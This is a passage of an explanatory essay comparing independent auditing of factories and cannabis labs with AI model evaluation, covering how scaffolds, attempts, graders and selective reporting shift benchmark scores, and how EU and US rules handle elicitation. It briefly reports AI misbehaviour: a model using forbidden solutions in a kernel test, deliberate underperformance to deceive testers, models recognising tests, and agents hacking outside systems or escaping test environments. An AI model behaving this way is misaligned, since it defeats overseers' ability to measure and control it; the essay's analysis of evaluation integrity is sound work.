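Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, this table gives the share of readings that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit:

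| Who chose the auditor | In auditors' reports | In repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| The factory | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment | 39% | 14% |

Auditors chosen by the factory reported 7 percent of particulate readings as above the limit, but 59 percent were above it when the measurements were repeated. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The reform cut such false reports by about 80 percent.

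A difference in method can't explain these gaps, because auditors and colleges used the same equipment and standardized procedures. Many auditors had probably not followed any method, since factories under the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The reform also didn't simply attract more honest auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at factories assigned to it than at factories that had hired it.

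About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few very dirty factories under the old system influence the estimate, and limiting the weight of their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

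Honest reports changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many remained over the limit. This fits the regulator's penalties. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of its actions on readings above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of its actions on readings less than one and a half times the limit.

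The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For instance, without repeat measurements, an assigned auditor could keep the fee and also take a bribe from the factory. The results therefore support independent assignment with checks more strongly than assignment alone.

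### What each reform can reach

In Gujarat, false reporting was widespread despite a standard method. But even honest, independently assigned laboratories can disagree if each uses its own method. A simple model shows how false reporting and differences between methods combine.

Suppose five laboratories could test cannabis flower that contains exactly 25 percent THC. Differences in method give their results a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and differences in leniency or care give a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the two causes are independent, the total standard deviation is √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5 points. A grower who knows which laboratory reports the highest results will pick that one, and the highest of five results is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

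| Who picks the laboratory | Method | Average label | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grower | Each laboratory's own | 27.9% | 3.4 points |
| Grower | One standard method | 26.7% | 2.0 points |
| Random draw | Each laboratory's own | 25.0% | 2.5 points |
| Random draw | One standard method | 25.0% | 1.5 points |

The typical error is the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight. Random assignment removes the average inflation, but growers with identical flower get different labels by chance. The standard method leaves some inflation but produces smaller errors overall. But if leniency had a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 1.5, random assignment alone would give the smaller typical error, 3.6 points against 4.0 for the standard method.

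The model assumes that leniency averages out across laboratories. If all the laboratories have inflated their results to keep clients, choosing one at random will at first produce inflated labels too. Over time, though, random selection removes their reason to inflate results.

Neither reform guarantees a fair sample. A grower can hand over the most potent buds, and the laboratory will measure them correctly. Having the laboratory's staff take the sample helps only if they choose it without the grower's guidance. Even under Gujarat's reform, factories knew in advance when auditors would visit, so they could run their pollution controls properly just for that day. Auditors would catch this by visiting unannounced. Neither reform helps if the method measures the wrong thing, which was Dyson's complaint about testing vacuum cleaners empty. Regulators can combine the two reforms, as Japan's transport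 ministry did when it retested Mitsubishi's cars by the official method.

### Cost, capacity and other fields

Opponents of independent testing point to its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost in Gujarat at $1,300 per factory and the benefits from lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does.

The estimates for California's 2026 proposal are much worse. ERA Economics estimates that the package, which also covers product tracking and tax records, would cost $112 million and bring benefits of $29 million. According to the Department of Cannabis Control's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Action* (2026), the package would eliminate about 857 jobs and 47 businesses. But most of the cost would fall on businesses that make or sell non-compliant products, and the benefits figure excludes the value of better health.

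A system like Gujarat's need not be expensive for this industry. ERA Economics reports that a thorough test costs about $450 and a quick, inaccurate one about $250. Thorough tests of all 114,315 batches tested in 2024 would cost $51 million, about 1 percent of the state's $4.6 billion in legal retail sales. Sellers already pay much of this. Repeating a fifth of the tests would add about $10 million, plus the cost of collecting samples.

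Capacity is a more serious problem, at least at first. A week after California's standard method became compulsory, only 18 of 38 laboratories were ready to test flower with it, according to Cannabis Business Times' *Only 18 of 38 Labs Compliant to Test California's Cannabis Flower*. Laboratory licences peaked at 51 in July 2022 and fell to 26 by January 2025. Much of this decline came before the rule, and ERA Economics suggests that competition from laboratories that inflated potency may have driven others out. A longer transition would ease the shortage. Random assignment can also attract testers if the fee is adequate. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to take part than the researchers needed. But with only a few laboratories, the same laboratory would often test the same grower, which makes collusion easier.

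Gujarat's results may not transfer well to other fields. An auditor there could measure standard pollutants in a one-day visit without knowing much about the factory. A financial auditor needs time to learn a client's accounts, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for several years. Outside testers of AI models may also need time to learn how a system works. For a new medicine, an assigned laboratory could run the company's validated test but would struggle to design a better one. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges that repeated the measurements could start colluding with auditors.

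### A trial of both reforms

A trial could separate the effects of the method and the tester by varying them independently. California could run it on cannabis gummies, because its standard method doesn't cover edibles. The regulator would first need a validated method for them, and would then assign products at random to four groups:

| | Laboratory's own method | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
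| Seller chooses and pays the laboratory | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Regulator assigns the laboratory and pays from a pool | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Laboratories should receive the same fee in every group, because higher pay could otherwise explain any improvement. The regulator should take the samples itself and send part of each to a reference laboratory, without telling the first laboratory which products it will recheck. It should recheck the same share of products in every group, since the Gujarat experiment could not separate the effect of assignment from the effect of checking. Each laboratory should also test products from all four groups, so that differences between laboratories don't distort the comparison.

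The main outcome would be the reported THC minus the reference result, as a percentage of the reference result. Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of a standard method when sellers still choose the laboratory. Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show the effect of independent assignment when laboratories keep their own methods. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across products, about 500 products would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 3 percentage points from either reform. Testing whether the effect of a standard method is 3 points larger under independent assignment would take about 2,000 products.

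## What AI developers can choose when they test a model

A cannabis grower in California can choose which laboratory tests its flower, but the state now sets the method for measuring THC. An AI developer usually chooses both the tester and the method. It often tests its own model, on tasks it has picked and with software it has written, and then decides which results to publish. Some of these choices barely affect the score, while others can nearly double it.

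Suppose a developer wants to know how well its model repairs software. It picks a benchmark, leaves out any tasks that won't run on its computers, and writes a prompt telling the model what to do. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. It connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model open files and run programs, and it limits how much computing the model may use. It also decides how many attempts the model gets and what counts as a success.

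| Setting | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | No common scale for comparing scores |
| Subset of tasks | About 0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, and 3.2 at most |
| Prompt and temperature | 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, which could be chance |
| Programming interface | 64 to 87 on Tau² |
| Scaffold | 42% to 78% on CORE-Bench |
| Number of attempts | Model beat a human expert in one trial but not in the others |
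| Computing budget | 14.8% to 16.3% on a coding test, at three times the cost |
| Grader | 52% to 74% on MMAD, for identical answers |
| Which results to publish | Unknown, because developers don't list the results they leave out |

These figures come from different models and benchmarks, so they give only a rough idea of which settings matter most.

### Which tasks to include

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from popular Python projects. The model writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. Developers have often left out tasks that did not run reliably on their systems. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

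Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, leaves out 16 tasks. It estimates that omitting them would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9 to 59.8 percent. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solved every other task and none of those 16. Such a result is unlikely, since models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

Switching benchmarks can change how capable a model appears. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead. The company said SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training.

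That is a good reason to drop a benchmark, and this one also had little room left for improvement. By September, the top seven models in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) scored between 95 and 97 percent, all using the same simple scaffold. But a developer might also drop a benchmark because a rival now scores higher, and could give the same public explanation.

### Prompts, temperature and interfaces

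GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers, so a tester has relatively little to decide. Even so, Epoch AI found that four popular software packages for running it used different prompts or default temperatures. The default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent.

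The differences were not statistically significant. For a model that answers 77 percent of questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 198), or about 3 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4.2 points, so a gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI also saw variation of this size when it repeated the test with the same settings.

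Prompts and temperature may still affect scores. A tester would need about 770 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 6 points between two settings. A developer could exploit the noise by trying many prompts and publishing the best score, much as Mitsubishi kept its best coasting runs. But Epoch AI found that developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond matched those from independent tests, so there is no sign of large inflation on this benchmark.

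Wording may matter more for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 test runs of 14 models, reports that rewording a request without changing its meaning could make an agent fail. The same agent also often got different results on repeated runs of a task under identical conditions, so a single run could considerably overstate or understate its ability.

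The software that connects the tester to the model can have a much larger effect. Epoch AI cites a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a simulated customer service test, between the Chinese developer MiniMax's own interface and the widely used Chat Completions interface. MiniMax (2025) reports the original figures for the related Tau² test, on which its M2 model scored 87 with access to its earlier reasoning and 64 without it.

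M2 alternates between reasoning and using tools. Chat Completions has no way to return the model's earlier reasoning to it at the next step, so the model loses its plans and intermediate conclusions. Keeping the reasoning helped on all five benchmarks that MiniMax reported, but by very different amounts:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | 87 | 64 | 23 |
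| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

MiniMax had a commercial reason to publish these figures, since it recommends its own service to customers. But its explanation is plausible, and implies that an outside tester using a standard interface could badly underestimate a model without noticing anything wrong.

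Anyone can host an open model, and the choice of host can also affect the model's score. Epoch AI found that some hosting companies returned errors or cut answers short. One host never received the setting for how hard the model should reason, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Unlike in its usual tests, Epoch AI counted errors that persisted after several retries as wrong answers, so a careful tester would probably see smaller differences between hosts.

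### Scaffolds

Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI does not say whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. A model that scored 60 percent would rise to 71 percent with a gain of 11 percentage points, but only to about 67 percent with a relative gain of 11 percent.

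Epoch AI probably means points. An earlier review by the group, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, said that a good scaffold could improve performance by "up to 20%" and gave three examples:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2% | 7.9 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 33.2% | 10.2 | 44% |
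| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% | 57.6% | 24.6 | 75% |

The "up to 20%" figure roughly matches the gains in points but is far from the relative gains. The DeepSeek example compares Epoch AI's result with the developer's, so other settings may also have differed.

The largest scaffold effect comes from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Researchers at Princeton had built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, so that they could compare models on equal terms. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with it. Then another researcher, Nicholas Carlini, told them that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. They checked this and reported the results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

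| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | About 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1 with the standard scaffold but far higher with Claude Code. This resembles the problem with testing vacuum cleaners empty, where a consistent method could rank a new design too low. The researchers were not sure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

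Scaffolds still seem to matter for the models of late 2026. MBABench 2.0 tests how well agents build financial models in spreadsheets. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, OpenAI's Astra passes 16 of the 101 tasks (15.8 percent) when it runs in Codex, the company's coding tool, and 8 (7.9 percent) in ChatGPT. The standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap is suggestive but could be due to chance.

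Epoch AI says that a standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models, but that assessing the limits of AI ability requires leading products such as Claude Code. A scaffold built for one model can bring out more of its ability, but if the developer has also tuned the scaffold to the benchmark, the score is a weaker guide to how the model would do on other work.

### Attempts and computing budgets

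A model that solves a task one time in five has a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. The verdict can therefore depend on whether the tester reports the average or the best result. For example, Anthropic ran 30 trials of each of its automated tests of AI research ability on Claude Opus 4.6 and, for most of the tests, gave the best score in its February 2026 report.

In one of these tests, the model had to forecast a series of numbers. On the medium version, a human expert's solution had an error of 5.8, and the model's best result was 5.76. The model beat the expert in only one trial, so its average error would probably have been higher than the expert's.

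Reporting a model's best result is cautious when the question is whether the model could be dangerous, because a determined user can try many times and one success can matter a great deal. In an advertisement, the same practice overstates the performance a customer can expect, since someone who tries once will usually get a worse result.

A larger computing budget may help less than a better scaffold. Snorkel AI lists results for GPT-6 Astra on a test of whether code stays sound as an agent keeps adding to it. The model fully solved 16.3 percent of 196 checkpoints at the highest effort setting, at $3.87 per checkpoint, and 14.8 percent at medium effort, at $1.33 per checkpoint. The difference is about three checkpoints, which could easily be due to chance, and the two runs also used different versions of Codex.

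Time limits also affect tests in which people work with a model. Anthropic asked experts to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and counted the critical failures in each one. Experts using Claude Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6 failures, while those using the newer Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6. The newer model seemed slightly less helpful, but Anthropic acknowledged that the shorter time may have contributed to the difference. The difference did not affect the conclusion, because the company's threshold for concern was fewer than 1.8 failures.

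### Graders

Even a multiple-choice test needs rules for grading. Some models write a rambling paragraph when the prompt asks for a single letter. The grading program can then pick the option that the reply most resembles or treat the reply as no answer.

*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) applied both rules to identical answers from several models. On MMAD, a test with 1,670 questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1 percent under the lenient rule and 52.2 percent under the strict one. Pixtral-12B's score fell from 65.6 to 44.4 percent. The choice of rule made no difference for three models that always gave a clear letter. The effect was smaller on other benchmarks, up to 9 points on one and about 1 point on another. But according to the paper, even 3 points is often the entire gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on a competitive benchmark.

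Many tests with longer answers use an AI model as the grader, and that model may favour its own answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked for this in cybersecurity tests where GPT-5.4 was both the grader and one of the models tested. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 regraded the stored answers of nine models and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6 percent of verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher when it graded itself, and it ranked first with either grader.

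AI graders are also generally accurate, according to *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026). The study varied the prompt, the rating scale and the grading model, and found that graders classified answers correctly 96.5 percent of the time on average. The choice of grading model caused the most variation of the factors tested. For clear factual questions, a developer probably gains little by switching from one strong AI grader to another.

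Errors in the answer key can matter more. After the Princeton researchers switched Opus 4.5 to Claude Code on CORE-Bench, they reviewed its remaining failures by hand. The automatic grader had rejected correct answers on eight tasks, for instance because of a tiny rounding difference. The researchers also removed one task that nobody could complete any more. The score rose from 78 to 95 percent. Few of these errors had shown up when the best agents scored about 20 percent, because those agents rarely got far enough to trigger them.

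This kind of review can introduce its own bias. A developer that checks only its model's failures will find answers the grader wrongly rejected but not those it wrongly accepted, so the corrections can only raise the score. Checking a random sample of successes as well would avoid this.

A grader can also apply its rule correctly and still measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified accepts a fix if it passes the automatic tests, but a program's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and whether it breaks something else. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers judged whether they would accept each of 296 fixes written by AI. On average, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

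That figure is already adjusted for how strict the maintainers are. They accepted only 68 percent of a set of human-written fixes that the projects had already adopted, so METR counted a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34 percent as scoring 50. Developers who quote the benchmark score are reporting a real result, but readers who take it as the share of usable fixes will overestimate how many fixes are usable.

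### High scores for a product launch

A company launching a model benefits from high scores and decides which ones to announce. Suppose two equally good models each beat the other on 10 of 20 benchmarks. If both developers announce only their wins, each can truthfully present its model as the leader. A developer that tests a rival's model for comparison can also put less work into the prompt or scaffold for that model than for its own.

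Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. They found 231 different benchmarks, of which 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5 percent in only one release. Even the most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in just under half of the announcements. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

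This shows that developers select different tests, and that a buyer often can't compare two models using their announcements. It doesn't show that developers chose the tests because their models did well on them. The sample included models that generate images, sound and video, which need different tests from chatbots. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them. The study also left out model cards, the technical documents that accompany many releases, and these may include results missing from the announcements.

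Some findings suggest that marketing influenced the presentation. LiveCodeBench is a test of programming, but only 53.7 percent of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others described it as a test of reasoning or agents, and one developer listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks serve more as a way to tell a story of progress than as standard measurements.

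Developers also kept using a benchmark after others had found serious errors in it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60 percent of the announcements that mentioned the test came after that report. But developers can have an innocent reason to keep a flawed benchmark, because readers want to compare a new model with older ones tested on it.

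A complete record of the benchmarks a developer ran would show whether the developer hides bad results. If it ran 40 benchmarks and announced only the 10 on which it compared best with its rivals, the selection would be obvious.

### Missing settings

Developers rarely publish enough detail with a score for someone else to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the basic settings. These were the temperature and the maximum answer length for ordinary benchmarks, plus the scaffold, the plan for the test and its limits for agents.

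At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the temperature was missing for 93.9 percent. For agents, the plan and limits were always missing, even though testers have the most freedom there through their choice of scaffold and budget.

Developers reported fewer of their test settings than outsiders did. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' reports gave 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers' reports gave none. Part of this gap may come from how the project collected its data, because outsiders often use standard software that records the settings automatically. A setting that a developer mentioned only in a footnote could be missing from the database.

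Outsiders seldom repeat a test to check its result. For 98.2 percent of the pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several parties had reported scores, these differed by more than the project's threshold of 5 percent in 7.2 percent of pairs. In the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same metric, the share above the threshold was 51.9 percent. Reuel and colleagues applied the same threshold to large and small benchmarks, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond, two runs done in good faith could easily differ by 5 points.

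### Low scores near a capability threshold

When a model is near a capability threshold, its developer may prefer a low score to a high one. The developer can report a result accurately and still understate what the model can do if it keeps an old scaffold, allows only one attempt or uses an interface that drops the model's reasoning.

Independent testers can understate a model's performance by a wide margin. The Princeton researchers had no reason to want Opus 4.5 to fail, and they had built their scaffold, CORE-Agent, specifically for CORE-Bench. Yet the model scored 42 percent with CORE-Agent and 78 percent with Claude Code. The researchers discovered the gap only because someone else tried another scaffold. Epoch AI likewise reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly after it upgraded its scaffold and raised its computing limits in February 2026. If honest testers can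 miss this much, a low score from a developer is weak evidence that the developer was trying to get one.

Reports from late 2025 show that some developers described much more elicitation work than others. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, compared the safety documents of eight companies:

| Developer | Elicitation reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts, prompts revised after studying failures |
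| OpenAI | Tools, scaffolds, 12 attempts at hacking challenges, versions of the model trained not to refuse |
| Google DeepMind | Tools, scaffolds, 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned |

A company may have done elicitation that it didn't mention, or listed many techniques but applied them badly, so its report is weak evidence of how close a test came to the model's real limit.

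### A scaffold that changed the result

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a scaffold can take a model past a threshold. In one test, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does much of the calculation on an AI chip. Anthropic had estimated how long a human expert would need to reach various speeds. The model's best program ran 190 times as fast as the original with the company's standard scaffold, and 427 times as fast with an experimental one.

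| Speedup required | What it represents | Standard scaffold (190×) | Experimental scaffold (427×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | About 1 hour of expert work | Reached | Reached |
| 100× | Anthropic's threshold for this test | Reached | Reached |
| 200× | About 8 hours of expert work | Not reached | Reached |
| 300× | About 40 hours of expert work | Not reached | Reached |

The standard result puts the model just short of a day's expert work on this task, while the other result puts the same model beyond a full working week. The comparison uses the best run with each scaffold, so the number of attempts could also have affected it. Someone also has to check that such a fast program is valid, because in two parts of a kernel test Opus 4.6 used solutions that the rules explicitly forbade.

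The model had already passed the formal threshold of 100 with the standard scaffold, so the better scaffold did not change the outcome of this test. It did affect Anthropic's wider judgement of whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, a capability that would have triggered further safety requirements. Anthropic concluded that it could not, but called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and cited the kernel result as one reason.

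Another test result in the same report was much closer to its threshold. Anthropic gave the model 45 of the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified and set the threshold at 22.5 solved, averaged over 10 trials. The model solved 21.24, 2.8 percentage points short. If a better scaffold had added 7.9 percentage points, as one did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the full benchmark, the model would have solved 24.8 and crossed the threshold. The practical effect would have been small, because Anthropic had already adopted the security measures tied to that threshold.

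### Neglect or strategy?

Anthropic doesn't appear to have tried to hide what the model could do. The company tried a better scaffold, published the more alarming result and usually reported the best of many trials. It also prepared a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which its policy would have required if the model had crossed the research threshold.

Anthropic's final decision relied on a judgement that is harder to check. Most of the automated tests had become too easy to rule anything out, so it surveyed 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether better scaffolds and tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do the job.

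Anthropic then contacted those last five, several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It reports that all of them either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into such a replacement. The report describes no similar follow-up with the other eleven. The five may well have misunderstood the question, but some of the eleven may have too, and rechecking only the five could lower the number who believed it but not raise it.

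Anthropic also relied on a comparison with its staff in July 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Such a comparison avoids having to choose a scaffold for a benchmark, but outsiders can't rerun it.

For most developers, there is too little information to tell whether weak elicitation is strategic or rushed. Good elicitation takes time, and staff often have to test a new model shortly before its release. A scaffold that worked for the previous model may hold back the next one, as CORE-Agent did. A developer may also put its best engineers on the tests that customers will see. In each case, the danger score would be too low without anyone intending it.

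Researchers could separate these explanations by giving an independent team the same model and a fixed amount of time to raise its scores. The shortfall would be the team's score minus the developer's:

- **Haste** would produce similar shortfalls on marketing benchmarks and danger tests.
- **Neglect of safety testing** would produce larger shortfalls on danger tests, whether or not the model was close to a threshold.
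- **Strategy** would produce the largest shortfalls for models that the independent team placed just above a threshold, where a small understatement avoids the new requirements.

Suppose the average shortfall on danger tests is 6 points for models far from any threshold and 15 points for models just above one. Neglect would explain the difference only if developers happened to be busier when their models were close to a threshold. Published scores might also cluster just below the threshold, much as THC results in Washington and Nevada clustered just above 20 percent. Either pattern would be hard to detect, because only a few developers release models near a capability threshold each year and each uses its own tests, whereas the cannabis studies had many thousands of results.

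## Should AI evaluation have reference methods?

On paper, European law already limits how freely developers can test their most capable models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But the Act does not specify a protocol that could serve as a reference method, and nobody seems to have adopted one under it since.

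### What European law requires

Article 55 allows for a harmonised standard, which a European standards body would write at the European Commission's request. A developer that followed it would be presumed to comply. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the standards now in preparation focus on high-risk AI systems, not on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. In the meantime, developers can rely on a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

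The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with dangerous capabilities, sets a criterion instead of naming a test method. Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Developers must minimise the risk of underestimating a model and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. The appendix suggests measures such as more computing power, better scaffolds and further training, but doesn't specify how much of each is enough.

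It does set two minimum requirements. The developer must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and it must match the way it expects customers to use the model. A company that sells its model inside an advanced coding tool therefore can't rely on tests with a bare scaffold.

The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond "best practice". Best practice is whatever developers of the models the code covers accept as best at the time, so the standard partly depends on the companies it applies to. Each developer also defines its own risk tiers, the levels of risk at which it must add safeguards, so it has a large say in both the limit and the method for testing against it.

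### What enforcement has brought

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

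Publicly visible enforcement has since concerned incidents more than test methods. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. None of this has settled how much elicitation is enough. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

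The European Commission can also run its own tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the same access to a model as the developer's employees have. The rules on these evaluations cover access, deadlines and the independence of outside experts, but don't specify which tests to use, so the Commission's testers will have to choose tasks, scaffolds and budgets, as developers do.

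### American guidance and laws

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

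A second draft, from August, is NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The draft describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, so a hospital and a bank using the same model could end up with quite different tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the framework as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests".

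State laws also leave the method open. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and summarise what they find, but it prescribes no benchmark or scaffold. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, likewise relies on developers' own safety plans. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would instead have the Department of Energy run standardised tests, and developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced model. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025.

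Governments have agreed on some common practices through an international network on AI measurement (NAAIMES), which includes public bodies from ten members, among them the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced the network's first list of practices and open questions in February. But the fuller document that followed in July (NAAIMES, 2026) offers the least guidance where a tester's choices can change the result most. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards and the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for advice on designing scaffolds.

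### One setup for every model

Supporters of a prescribed setup want every developer to run the same tasks with the same scaffold, budget, number of attempts and grader. Buyers could then compare models directly, and a developer could not try many setups and publish only the best score. If a developer tried 20 equally good setups, each with a standard error of 3 points, the best score would on average be 5.6 points too high.

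A prescribed test must be stable enough for developers to repeat it, but a stable public test leaks into training data. If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and can solve a share p of the remaining tasks, then:

score = m + (1 − m) × p

A model that can solve 60 percent of new tasks but has memorised 20 percent of the test will score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60, or 68 percent. On a test for dangerous capabilities, this error overstates the danger, which is the safer direction. But a developer that knows the questions can also lower the model's score, for instance by removing the facts needed to answer them from the training data while leaving similar knowledge in place.

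A fixed test is also easier for a model to recognise, much as Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and recommended abandoning it 18 months later. The AI Office plans to review the code of practice at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, so a benchmark written into it could be obsolete before the first review. Regulators could deal with this by keeping the list of benchmarks outside the code and running old and new tests side by side for a few months. A standing European taskforce for evaluation standards, which some researchers have proposed, could do this.

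A prescribed scaffold is harder to defend. If a law had required the standard scaffold for CORE-Bench, the official results would have placed a newer Claude model below an older one, even though the newer model easily beats the older one with Anthropic's own tool.

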